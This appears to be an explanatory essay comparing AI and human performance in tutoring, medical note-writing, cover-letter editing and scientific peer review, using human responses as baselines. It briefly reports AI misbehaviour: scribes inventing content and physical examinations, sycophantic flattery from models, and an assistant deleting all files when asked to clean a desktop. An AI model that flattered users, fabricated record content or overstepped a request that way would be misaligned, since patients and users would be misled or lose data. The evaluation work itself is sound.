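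People also differ from each other in when they follow up, so perfect agreement with a person would have been the wrong target for the model. In the emotional-support chats, agreement on follow-ups (kappa) was 0.36 between two people and 0.12 between a person and GPT-3.5, so the model agreed with people much less than they agreed with each other.

Part of the cause may be training on preferences, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. In one set of such pairs, 13.8% of the preferred responses contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The more the researchers trained a small model on this set, the less it agreed with the human supporters on all three moves. Prompting was not a good remedy. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, its follow-ups rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of turns, well above the human rate. Agreement on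 follow-ups improved to 0.26, but agreement on clarifications stayed at about zero.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines real exchanges between people and chatbots. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2%, so the paper describes models as three times less likely than humans to clarify. But users and assistants have different jobs. In another collection, where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, so the chatbots asked as often as people doing the same job.

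Other differences remain when chatbots are compared with human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. In 45% of their turns, the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots and 3% with human assistants. The researchers warn that the tasks differ between the collections, which may explain some of these gaps.

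### An expert, a novice and seven models

Abdulsalam and Aroyehun analysed 2,444 replies to student errors in 296 maths dialogues. An expert and seven models replied to every error, and a novice to 76. Human annotators had rated each reply on four questions:

1. Does it recognise that the student has made a mistake?
2. Does it make clear where the mistake is?
3. Does it offer guidance, such as an explanation or a hint?
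4. Does it make clear what the student should do next?

A "yes" earns 2 points, "to some extent" 1 and "no" 0, so a reply can score up to 8. Some mistakes are harder to respond to than others, so the researchers subtracted from each reply's score the average for all replies to the same mistake. For example, if the expert scores 7, the novice 3 and the seven models average 5, the overall average is 5, so the expert's adjusted score is 2 and the novice's is -2.

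Experts scored clearly above average and novices clearly below. The larger models generally came close to the experts. Phi-3, a small model, did about as badly as the novices, but Mistral 7B, also small, did well. GPT-4 was good at finding mistakes but weaker at making the next step clear, which was the experts' greatest strength.

The models also asked students to explain their reasoning less often than the experts did, and pressed them less to check their accuracy. Their replies were longer, more polite and harder to read. One sentence in the paper describes restating the student's words as more common in the models' replies than in the experts', but then puts every model below the experts. The abstract's claim that models underuse experts' strategies fits the lower figure, but the finding is too unclear to rely on.

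Some of the difference in style may come from the instructions. A sample prompt included instructions to respond "in a useful and caring way" and in no more than one sentence. The first encourages politeness, and the one-sentence limit would make replies score as harder to read, because the readability formula penalises long sentences. One model's reply has nearly 100 words without a full stop. It first suggests that the student has made a small mistake, then confirms that the answer is correct.

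The measures of teaching moves vary in quality too. The researchers checked their classifiers on the replies with the most extreme scores, which should be the easiest cases. Given one reply that pressed for reasoning and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 79% of the time. For pressing for accuracy, the figure was only 61%, where guessing would give 50%. The finding about reasoning is therefore more reliable. The politeness classifier gave its lowest score to "Talk me through why you subtracted 60 from 100?", which is blunt but not rude, so tutors who ask directly for an explanation may be scored as impolite.

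It's also unclear how expert the experts were. Only Bridge has novice replies, so the other 220 dialogues presumably come from MathDial. *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the MathDial tutors as crowd workers and notes that many of their replies just ask the student to try again, and that some tutors became frustrated. Matching these tutors' average score is a lower standard than matching the experienced teachers who wrote the expert replies in Bridge.

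All seven models are now old. Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, tested the more recent GPT-5 and found that 96.2% of its replies to students were factually correct, as judged by GPT-5 itself. They compared models with each other, not with human tutors, so their results can't show whether newer models still ask students for less reasoning than experts do.

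### What the second human baseline adds

Most of the models would look clearly better than the human if the novice were the only reference, and the best would look nearly equal to the expert if only the expert's score were used. Comparing the moves as well shows that a model can beat the novice, match the expert's score and still teach differently from the expert.

A student's error in the sample prompt illustrates this. The tutor has asked the student to add the areas of two rectangles, 36 and 42, and the student answers 1,512, which is 36 × 42. The following two replies are invented. An expert might say, "You have the right two areas. What did you do with them to get 1,512?" A model might say, "Great effort! It looks like you multiplied 36 and 42, but to find the total area we need to add them, so could you try 36 + 42 and tell me what you get?"

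The model's reply could earn all 8 points. The expert's might earn only 5, because it doesn't locate the mistake and gives little guidance. But after the model's reply the student only has to add two numbers, while after the expert's the student still has to work out which operation was wrong. The expert's reply may teach the student more, or it may lead to another wrong answer and some frustration. We can't tell from the four ratings which is more likely.

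### Whether resembling an expert predicts learning

In the study by Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, annotators tended to give higher ratings to replies that pressed for accuracy or reasoning (standardised coefficients of 0.59 and 0.21) and slightly lower ratings to more polite replies (−0.16). These are correlations with the annotators' opinions, and no student answered the models' replies.

Scarlatos and colleagues tried to get closer to learning by predicting whether the student's next answer would be correct. They collected possible replies from the human tutors in MathDial and from several models, and gave each a score:

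score = λ × predicted chance of a correct answer + (1 − λ) × rating for good teaching.

The two parts count equally because λ is set to 0.5. One AI model made the prediction, and GPT-4o gave the rating. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

| Source of the reply | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Teaching rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
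| Human tutor | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama, untrained | 43% | 7.20 |
| Llama, trained to imitate the human tutors | 47% | 4.73 |
| Llama, trained on the combined score | 65% | 9.37 |

Imitating the human tutors barely changed the predicted chance of a correct answer and greatly reduced the teaching rating. Imitating a person is therefore a poor aim if that person's replies were poor. But GPT-4o rated its own replies highest, and AI ratings of teaching are often unreliable. Petukhova and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI judge's ratings correlated poorly, and often negatively, with people's ratings.

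A correct next answer is also a weak sign of learning. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen. The student mistakes the $60 she receives per dozen for her profit. The human tutor pointed out that the strawberries had cost her money and added "Try again", after which the student's predicted chance of success was 33%. With the reply from the model trained on the combined score, which was to work out $50 divided by 2, the predicted chance was 84%. A student can do that division without understanding profit. The researchers noticed that the trained model raised the predictions mainly by posing smaller, more concrete tasks.

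MathDial has no real students, and the same model supplied the predictions for both training and the final test. Two university students who compared replies without knowing the source preferred those of the trained model, but they barely agreed with each other about which reply would lead to a correct answer (a rank correlation of 0.06).

Experts' actions may also be a better guide than their explanations. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 320 tutoring excerpts from Bridge, each with a novice's and an expert's reply, and asked it to describe how the experts think. They compared the resulting advice with a three-step method that Wang and colleagues had developed by interviewing four expert teachers.

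They then asked people with no experience of maths tutoring to reply to students' mistakes, with or without advice. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. On average, novices without advice scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those given the experts' own method scored 0.43 below. Those given GPT-4o's advice scored 0.09 above the experts, a difference that was not statistically significant.

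Most of this advantage over the experts' method was in caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o advises tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and around 60% of the replies from novices who received this advice opened with a phrase such as "Good try". In the experts' method, encouragement is one of many options. A novice can copy an opening phrase in seconds, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o uncovered how experts diagnose mistakes.

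Eight experienced tutors also rated a sample of replies, and their scores correlated more strongly with GPT-4o's for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54). Cho and colleagues did not measure learning. Warmer replies score higher on their scale, but politeness was associated with slightly lower ratings in the study of seven models, so a friendly opening could raise a tutor's rating in one study and lower it in the other.

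### Trials that measure learning

Only a trial with real students can show whether they learn as much from an AI as from a person. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for many American graduate schools. The human tutors taught one-to-one by live video. Both kinds of tutor received the student's mistakes from a first test, and neither saw the questions on the final one, so they had the same information on these points.

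Students made equivalent gains with AI and human tutors. The researchers counted a true difference of up to a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction as equivalent, which would be 3 percentage points if students' gains had a standard deviation of 12 points. The AI tutors used only two prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it, and the researchers expect that more work on them would improve the results.

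*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. Some students chatted with human tutors. Others received messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, and expert tutors could revise these messages before approving them. Students in the LearnLM group solved 66.2% of new problems on subsequent topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had human tutors alone. Because the tutors could correct any bad draft, these results apply to supervised AI and don't show what students would learn from LearnLM alone.

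Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* describes AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback, and researchers warned that the evidence base for AI tutors is lacking. The finding about feedback identifies a fault in the teaching but doesn't show how much less the students learned.

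The disagreement with the other two trials may come from the subject, the age of the students or the particular AI tool. Results also vary widely in trials without human tutors:

- *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared an AI tutor with ordinary revision for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. The AI group scored 2.56 marks higher, or 0.33 standard deviations. Nearly a third of the students dropped out before the final test, and more of them were in the control group.
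- *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* covered 2,379 American undergraduates. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and reduced participation in the online course system by 0.90.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts a harmful result among college students with a study by the same researcher in which a little AI-powered practice may have helped struggling middle-school pupils. These trials compare AI tutoring with whatever students would otherwise have done, which is rarely an hour with a private tutor. An AI tutor could therefore improve on ordinary revision and still teach less than a human tutor would.

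An evaluator could test whether a particular difference between AI and human tutors matters, such as the AI asking students for less reasoning, by randomising single replies. Trials of whole lessons can't isolate the effect of one difference because the conversations diverge after the first reply. When a student makes a mistake, the platform would randomly send either the human tutor's reply or the AI's, and a human tutor would continue the lesson in both cases. A few days later, the student would try a new problem that needs the same skill.

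Such a trial would have to be large. If each student attempted one new problem and the true success rates were the 60.7% and 66.2% from the LearnLM trial, the evaluator would need about 1,200 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. A single reply probably has a smaller effect than a whole course of tutoring, so the trial would need even more students.

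## Writing medical notes

A recorded medical visit is easier to reuse than a tutoring session because the conversation ends before anyone writes the note. Several people and AI tools can therefore write notes from the same recording without affecting the conversation. *Ambient scribes* are AI tools that record the consultation, transcribe it and use a language model to draft a note, which the clinician is supposed to check, edit and sign.

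### How raters score a note

Most studies of scribes adapt the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which has nine criteria. Raters score each from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), so totals run from 9 to 45.

| Criterion | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Up to date | The note has the latest information |
| Accurate | Nothing in it is incorrect |
| Thorough | It covers every issue that matters to the patient |
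| Useful | It gives relevant information or analysis |
| Organised | Its structure helps the reader follow the patient's case |
| Comprehensible | It is clear and unambiguous |
| Succinct | It is brief and doesn't repeat itself |
| Synthesised | It reflects an understanding of the patient and an ability to plan care |
| Internally consistent | No part ignores or contradicts another |

Researchers who study scribes usually drop "up to date" and add criteria for faults common in AI writing. One version adds freedom from bias and from hallucination (invented content), which makes ten criteria and a maximum of 50. Its minimum is 10, so a score of 20 is closer to the bottom of the scale than it sounds. Every criterion counts equally, so a note could lose as many points for rambling as for a wrong dose.

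The evidence on whether raters agree is mixed. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) describes the original PDQI-9 as highly reliable. But *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI documentation, PDQI-9 is best suited to outpatient consultations and less suited to emergency care.

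### Two studies that used the same recordings for both sides

Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) published the larger comparison of scribes in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. They recorded five simulated primary care visits, with actors as the patients. As the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) explains, 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the recordings, and 30 blinded raters scored them. The clinicians included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Each visit had three human notes, 11 AI notes and six raters, according to The Hospitalist. (Three notes for each of five visits makes 15, which leaves three of the 18 clinicians unexplained.)

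The human notes scored higher on every visit. Awesome Capital's *Physicians Beat AI Scribes on Clinical Note Quality, Study Shows* (2026), a repost of a press report, gives all five pairs of scores:

| Visit | Difficulty with the sound | Human | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain | Background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 | 23.5 |
| Chest pain | Patient and clinician wore masks | 42.2 | 34.8 | 7.4 |
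| Heart failure, with a nurse | None reported | 38.4 | 32.8 | 5.6 |
| Pharmacy consultation | Patient's accent | 39.6 | 36.3 | 3.3 |
| New patient | Both speakers' accents | 41.8 | 38.7 | 3.1 |
| Average | | 41.2 | 32.6 | 8.6 |

The gaps in the two visits with accents were not statistically significant. The AI notes also scored lower on all ten criteria, and HealthDay (2026) reports that the largest deficits were in thoroughness (1.23 points out of 5), organisation (1.06) and usefulness (1.03).

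The other study is *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (2025), by Palm, Manikantan and colleagues at Suki, which sells an ambient scribe. It used 97 real visits from five specialties. For each specialty, one physician who had not treated the patients wrote notes from the recordings and transcripts. Suki's software wrote notes from the same material, and two reviewers in the specialty rated both without knowing which was which.

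The physicians' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Yet the reviewers preferred the AI note overall 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

Reviewers preferred the AI notes despite their lower average score because of how the average weights the criteria. The AI notes scored 0.43 points higher for thoroughness but 0.67 lower for succinctness. Without succinctness, the AI notes would have been ahead by about 0.02 points on average. The reviewers apparently noticed that the AI notes were wordy but gave this less weight than it has in the average.

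Palm and colleagues report high agreement between reviewers, but their statistic is lenient. It divides the variance between the reviewers' scores by the variance expected from random scoring, which is 2 on a five-point scale, and subtracts the result from 1. If two reviewers always gave scores one point apart, the variance would be 0.5 and the agreement would be 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75, which Palm and colleagues count as high. Reviewers who give nearly every note a 4 or a 5 can therefore seem to agree even if they disagree about which notes are better.

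### Why the results differ

The VHA's raters put the AI notes far behind, while Suki's put them almost level. Sound quality is part of the reason. Four of the VHA's five recordings had something that made speech harder to follow, while Suki excluded any recording too poor to transcribe. The noisy back pain visit alone accounts for more than half of the VHA's total gap. (In a report from the conference where Reddy presented the study, Melillo (2026) puts the noise and the masks in the same visit, which would make that recording even harder.)

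But bad sound can't explain the whole gap. The average gap in the other four visits was still nearly 5 points out of 50, or about half a point per criterion, which is ten times the gap in Suki's study. In the heart failure visit, which had no reported sound problem, the human notes scored 5.6 points higher.

The choice of visits may also have helped Suki's scribe. Only 126 of the 930 visits that Suki screened were eligible, mainly because the recordings had to be free of anything that might identify the patient. Visits without such details may be shorter or simpler than usual. The VHA, by contrast, deliberately tested difficult conditions, and its five visits are too few to represent primary care.

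The human baselines differ too. In Suki's study, one physician wrote the baseline notes for each specialty. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the two reviewers preferred the physician's note in 26 of 34 comparisons and the AI's in only 6. Without that specialty, reviewers would have preferred the AI notes 52% of the time and the human ones 30%, a lead of 22 percentage points instead of 8. That physician may have been unusually good at writing notes, or Suki's software may have been poor at obstetrics, but with only one physician we can't tell which. The VHA had three people write notes for each visit, which gives some idea of how much human notes vary, though they didn't face the time pressure of a working clinic.

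Suki tested only its own product, while the VHA's scores are averages over 11 tools. The VHA's contracts prevented the researchers from reporting on individual vendors. A clinic buys one tool, and the best could be much better than the average. On the new-patient visit, for example, one tool could have scored 43, above the human average of 41.8, while the other ten averaged 38.3.

Suki had a commercial interest in the result, and its authors chose which recordings to exclude and how to score the notes. They still reported results unfavourable to Suki, namely the AI's higher rate of hallucination and lower overall score. The VHA funded its own study and is a potential buyer of these tools, so it had less reason to favour them.

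Neither study describes current software. Suki's notes date from October 2024. The VHA study was part of a "technology sprint", and Microsoft (2024) describes a Veterans Affairs sprint for ambient scribes that ran from January to May 2024. If these were the same sprint, the VHA's AI notes were about two years old when the study appeared.

### The treating clinician and the outside note taker

Both studies gave the human note takers the same information as the AI by limiting them to the recording. The note takers hadn't examined the patient or read years of earlier notes. This makes it fair to compare how well each side turns a conversation into a note. But a scribe in a clinic usually replaces the writing of the treating clinician, who knows much more than the recording contains.

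An AI draft can leave out important parts of a patient's treatment plan. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an Australian outpatient trial, includes part of a draft for a patient waiting for bowel surgery, along with the clinician's final version. The draft's plan was to avoid antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The clinician kept that line but added that the patient should continue taking a daily antibiotic, amoxicillin, until surgery, with instructions for stopping and restarting it. Clinicians in the trial said that they read a patient's records before the visit and don't say everything aloud. They might describe a scan to the patient in general terms, while the patient's family doctor needs the precise findings.

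Fox and colleagues, who sell AI evaluation tools but not scribes, estimated how much missing patient records might matter. They ran three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations without giving them any patient records, and AI reviewers confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. Some errors were invented names, sexes or dates, which a patient record might have supplied. Excluding these lowers the figure to 24.8%, so most of the faulty notes had other errors. Two of the scribes reported physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician had said that an examination wasn't possible, so missing information doesn't explain the error.

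A comparison with the treating clinician's own note includes the missing knowledge. Before their trial began, Memon and colleagues ran an AI scribe in the background in five clinics while the clinicians wrote their notes as usual. A senior clinician scored 18 pairs of notes on eight PDQI-9 criteria. The clinicians' notes averaged 34.6 out of 40 and the AI's averaged 37.06. The AI's notes had their largest advantage in organisation and thoroughness, while the clinicians' notes scored slightly higher on accuracy.

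The table below converts the three studies' scores to averages per criterion. Each study used its own raters and criteria, so scores can only be compared within a row.

| Study | Who wrote the human notes | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHA | Clinicians working from a recording, three per visit | 4.12 | 3.26 |
| Suki | A physician working from a recording, one per specialty | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Australian trial | The treating clinicians | 4.32 | 4.63 |

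The AI did best against the clinicians who knew the most, perhaps because they wrote their notes during ordinary clinics, with other patients waiting, while the VHA's note takers had no such pressure. If so, the Australian figures are closer to what would have happened without AI.

The evidence is thin, however. One member of the team running the trial scored all 18 pairs. He checked the notes against the scribe's own transcript, so a misheard word could appear in both the transcript and the AI's note and look correct. He also rated only the AI notes for hallucination, which was defined as including anything that couldn't be verified from the transcript. By that definition, a clinician's note would have failed for properly including an unspoken finding or an old diagnosis.

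In emergency departments that employ human scribes, the right comparison for an AI tool is a scribe. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of an AI tool with human scribes across 710 visits. The notes were of similar quality for adults, but the AI's were worse for children. Physicians also wrote more of the note themselves when using the AI than when working with a scribe.

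### Errors in the human notes

The treating clinician's note is not a reliable record of the visit either. Weiner and colleagues recorded 49 visits with 11 clinicians at Veterans Affairs clinics, none of whom used scribes, and compared the notes with the transcripts. Only 15 notes fully covered the medical issues patients raised, and 22 covered the psychological and social ones. Nearly half of the notes contained information that the researchers expected to find in the transcript but couldn't. They suspect it came from templates, which insert standard text whether or not the clinician has checked it. Some of this information may still have been true, because a transcript doesn't record what a clinician sees.

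Visits by actors posing as patients give firmer evidence, because researchers know the patient's true story. Weiner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which actors with hidden recorders visited 36 physicians. Across 105 visits, the physicians' notes contained 181 false findings and left out 455 true ones.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five family doctors checked notes from 57 mock consultations. Each consultation had four AI notes and one written by the doctor who conducted it, but the researchers didn't tell the checkers that any were human. On average, the checkers found 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in each human note.

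A senior clinician re-examined two of the human notes. One mistakenly reported that the patient's wife and children had been vomiting, when the patient had said that only one child had. In the other, the clinician found no errors, because the statements marked as incorrect were conditions the doctor had reasonably inferred. Some of the "hallucinations" in Suki's human notes may also have been reasonable inferences.

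Human notes contain errors too, so a single human note is a poor answer key, and an error rate for AI notes alone is hard to interpret. Fox and colleagues found that the rate also depends heavily on how strict the standard for confirming an error is. The share of sampled notes with at least one confirmed error was 28% under the strictest standard and 97% under the most lenient. They had no human notes from the same consultations, and they point out that any such notes would need the same review. Suki's 31% is informative mainly because the same reviewers found hallucinations in 20% of the physicians' notes.

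*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians rated 356 AI drafts of notes from their own visits. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and, in 5.3%, errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. The pilot had no similar ratings of notes written without AI, so it can't show whether the AI scribe made the records more or less safe.

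The question about omissions did use an imagined human baseline. Physicians reported whether the draft left out anything they would have included when writing without AI. Their answers can show what the AI missed, but not what they would have missed themselves. Suppose a physician would have recorded seven facts from a visit and the AI records eight, six of which are the same. The physician reports an omission because the draft lacks one of the seven, but the survey has no place to report the two facts that only the AI recorded.

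### Can edits to the draft replace a human baseline?

Hospitals already have data on how much clinicians change AI drafts, and it costs almost nothing to collect. Some researchers treat the edited note as the correct answer. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025), for example, measured how many characters differed between the AI's draft and the note the clinician submitted.

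But a clinician who edits a draft will often accept its structure, wording and choice of what to mention, and will stop once the note is good enough. The amount of editing therefore usually understates how different the clinician's own note would have been. Measuring edits also means counting any error the clinician overlooked as correct. One doctor in the Australian trial worried that busy colleagues would stop checking the drafts once they got used to the tool.

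The amount of editing also depends on the physician. In the California pilot, the median note had 9% of its words changed, and physicians left 14.9% of notes untouched. The averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A range that wide probably reflects physicians' habits and specialties more than the quality of the drafts. A physician might leave a note untouched because it was perfect or because they hadn't read it.

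As with essays, a small edit can matter a great deal. The physicians in California gave their highest harm rating to a draft that wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Fixing that error takes only a few words.

The formula can mislead too. Memon and colleagues report that clinicians used 58% of the AI's text verbatim, based on 21 pairs of drafts and final notes. Their measure, ROUGE-1 F1, is

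F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the draft + words in the final note).

If a clinician keeps all of a 300-word draft and adds 400 words, F1 is 600/1,000, or 0.6. If a clinician cuts a 700-word draft to 300 words and adds nothing, F1 is also 0.6. The clinician used the whole draft in the first case and less than half of it in the second, so a score of 0.58 doesn't mean that clinicians kept 58% of the text. Scores in the trial were lower in specialties such as endocrinology, where clinicians added more of the patient's history, and much of that editing supplied facts the scribe didn't have.

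Editing data would be more informative with a human comparison. In the study by Moramarco and colleagues, family doctors spent an average of 96.5 seconds reading and correcting each human-written note, so even another doctor's work gets edited. An evaluator could repeat this with a current AI scribe by mixing its drafts with colleagues' notes on the same visits, hiding the source and comparing the edits. Adding a few deliberate errors to both kinds of note would show how many the editors miss.

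A silent trial like the Australian one could go further by having the clinician write a note as usual and only then see and edit the AI's draft. Blinded raters with access to the recording and the patient's records would score the clinician's own note, the raw draft and the edited draft. This order keeps the AI from influencing the clinician's own note, but the clinician would probably edit the draft more carefully than usual after just writing a note. To measure ordinary editing, the evaluator would also need randomly chosen visits in which clinicians edited the draft without first writing their own note.

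## Deciding whether a departure from the human is a fault

A departure shows that an AI and a person acted differently, but not which of them acted better. The human response can't settle that, because it is one of the two responses in dispute. An evaluator can work through the question in four steps:

1. Check information parity. Did the person have facts, tools or instructions that the AI lacked?
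2. Compare the departure with the human spread. How often would competent people have done the same as the AI?
3. Reread the request. Did the AI break the user's instruction or defeat its purpose?
4. Judge the action on its merits, using facts, outcomes, blinded experts or the user's own opinion.

### One departure, step by step

In an invented example, a nurse is applying for a job after two years away from work caring for her father. Her cover letter explains the gap in one sentence. She asks for help: "Cut this to 250 words, but keep what the employer needs to know." A careers adviser working without AI keeps the sentence, but an AI deletes it.

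The evaluator learns that the adviser had also seen the nurse's CV, which shows the gap, while the AI had only the letter. The evaluator gives the AI the CV and repeats the request several times. The AI still deletes the sentence, so the missing CV does not explain the departure. If the AI had kept the sentence, the remedy would have been to supply the CV.

Another adviser might also have deleted the nurse's sentence. To check how common this is, the evaluator collects 40 letters that explain a career gap and has the AI and a different adviser shorten each one. The advisers delete the explanation from 12 letters and the AI from 24. Both delete it from the same eight letters, so the AI alone deletes it from 16 and the adviser alone from four, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.01). A competent adviser might therefore delete the nurse's sentence, but the AI deletes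 such explanations twice as often as the advisers do.

Next, the evaluator rereads the request. The letter is the right length, and people could disagree about whether an employer needs to know the reason for the gap, so the AI hasn't clearly broken the instruction. If the nurse had written "keep the part about my father", the deletion would be a fault whatever recruiters thought of the result. An AI can also follow the words of a request but defeat its purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

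To judge the deletion on its merits, the evaluator prepares two 250-word versions of the letter, one with the explanation of the gap and one without. Twenty recruiters read both without knowing where either came from. Fourteen would rather interview the applicant who explains the gap, two prefer the applicant who doesn't, and four have no preference. The nurse also wants the sentence back, so the deletion was a fault.

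The advisers' deletions need the same scrutiny. If recruiters think that three-quarters of the deletions on each side hurt the applicant, the AI has harmed 18 of the 40 letters and the advisers nine. All 27 deletions are faults, but replacing the advisers with the AI would raise the number of harmed letters by nine, from nine to 18. If the recruiters had preferred letters without explanations, the AI's habit of deleting them would have been an improvement.

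Experts and users will sometimes disagree with each other or with the facts. The nurse should make the final decision about what her letter reveals about her life. Users' approval is weaker evidence about matters of fact or about other people, because people rate flattering advice highly, as the sycophancy experiments showed.

### Human error and disagreement

One objection to human baselines is that an AI that matches people will match their mistakes, such as the false findings in physicians' notes. People also disagree with each other. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in both years one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

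These are good reasons not to use one person's response as an answer key. They matter less in the four-step procedure, where the human response only helps the evaluator find actions worth examining. Disagreement between people is also useful information, because it shows that an AI has done nothing unusual when it rejects a paper that one NeurIPS committee accepted.

For some questions, people's answers are the only standard. Ying and colleagues argue that for subjective matters, such as whether a joke is funny or an act is morally permissible, an AI should be compared with the whole distribution of human answers. Mathematical proofs and computer programs can be right or wrong whatever people think, and Ying and colleagues note that reproducing human errors in them may be counterproductive.

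The objection does expose a gap in the procedure, because when the AI and the person make the same mistake, there is no departure to investigate. In the example, both deleted the explanation from eight letters, and a search for departures would have skipped all of them. The evaluator should also judge a random sample of cases where the AI and the person agreed.

### Records of rushed work

Archives show what people did in the time they had, which may not be what they would defend on reflection. One scientist in the study by Kim and colleagues was impressed that an AI reviewer had read a paper's code, which the scientist didn't do regularly because it "would consume a substantial amount of time". Reading the code is a departure from past human reviews, but this expert approves of it.

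The work people did under ordinary pressure is still the better estimate of what would happen without the AI. To learn what they would endorse, the evaluator can ask them to redo a sample of it without a deadline, then show them the AI's response.

People may also endorse thoroughness more readily when it requires no work from them. A developer might agree that all 15 of an AI's comments on a code change are worth making, then ignore most of them on a busy day. It helps to ask whether the developer would want that many comments on every change.

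### When the AI does better

If an evaluator scores an AI by its similarity to a person, a response better than the person's gets a lower score than a copy of the person's response. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of scientific peer review by having experts judge the human and AI criticisms separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals.

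Three AI models reviewed each paper as it stood before human review. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so that the models couldn't look up the published paper or its reviews. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
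|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on the combined measure (p = 0.009), although more of its criticisms were wrong. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human. Of the AI criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 81.8% of those correct, so here too the human reviews were an incomplete list of valid criticisms.

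The comparison probably favors the AI reviewers in one respect. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer limited to five will leave out the trivial ones, while a person who also lists typos lowers their own percentage, though Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI. The best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that passed all three tests as GPT-5.2 did. The scientists also apparently knew which reviews came from AI, because a survey asked them which AI reviewers matched the best human. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

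Kim and colleagues also released an automatic benchmark that partly returns to treating human reviewers as the ceiling. It scores an AI reviewer on the share of its criticisms that are good and on the share of good human criticisms that it repeats. An AI that made five excellent criticisms no person had thought of would score zero on the second measure and therefore zero overall. The best model in the main comparison scored about 51 out of 100. The paper describes this as far below the human ceiling, but one human reviewer raised only about 26% of another's points.

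The human response becomes a more limiting target as models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. A program can check the results of these tasks, so that check should replace the human response as the target.

People are still harder for AI to match on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

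Comparing an AI with people can also reveal its faults even when it is better on average. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-pollution paper for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper describes the correction in detail. In 37 comments, the scientists noted that AI reviewers had claimed something was missing when the paper contained it.

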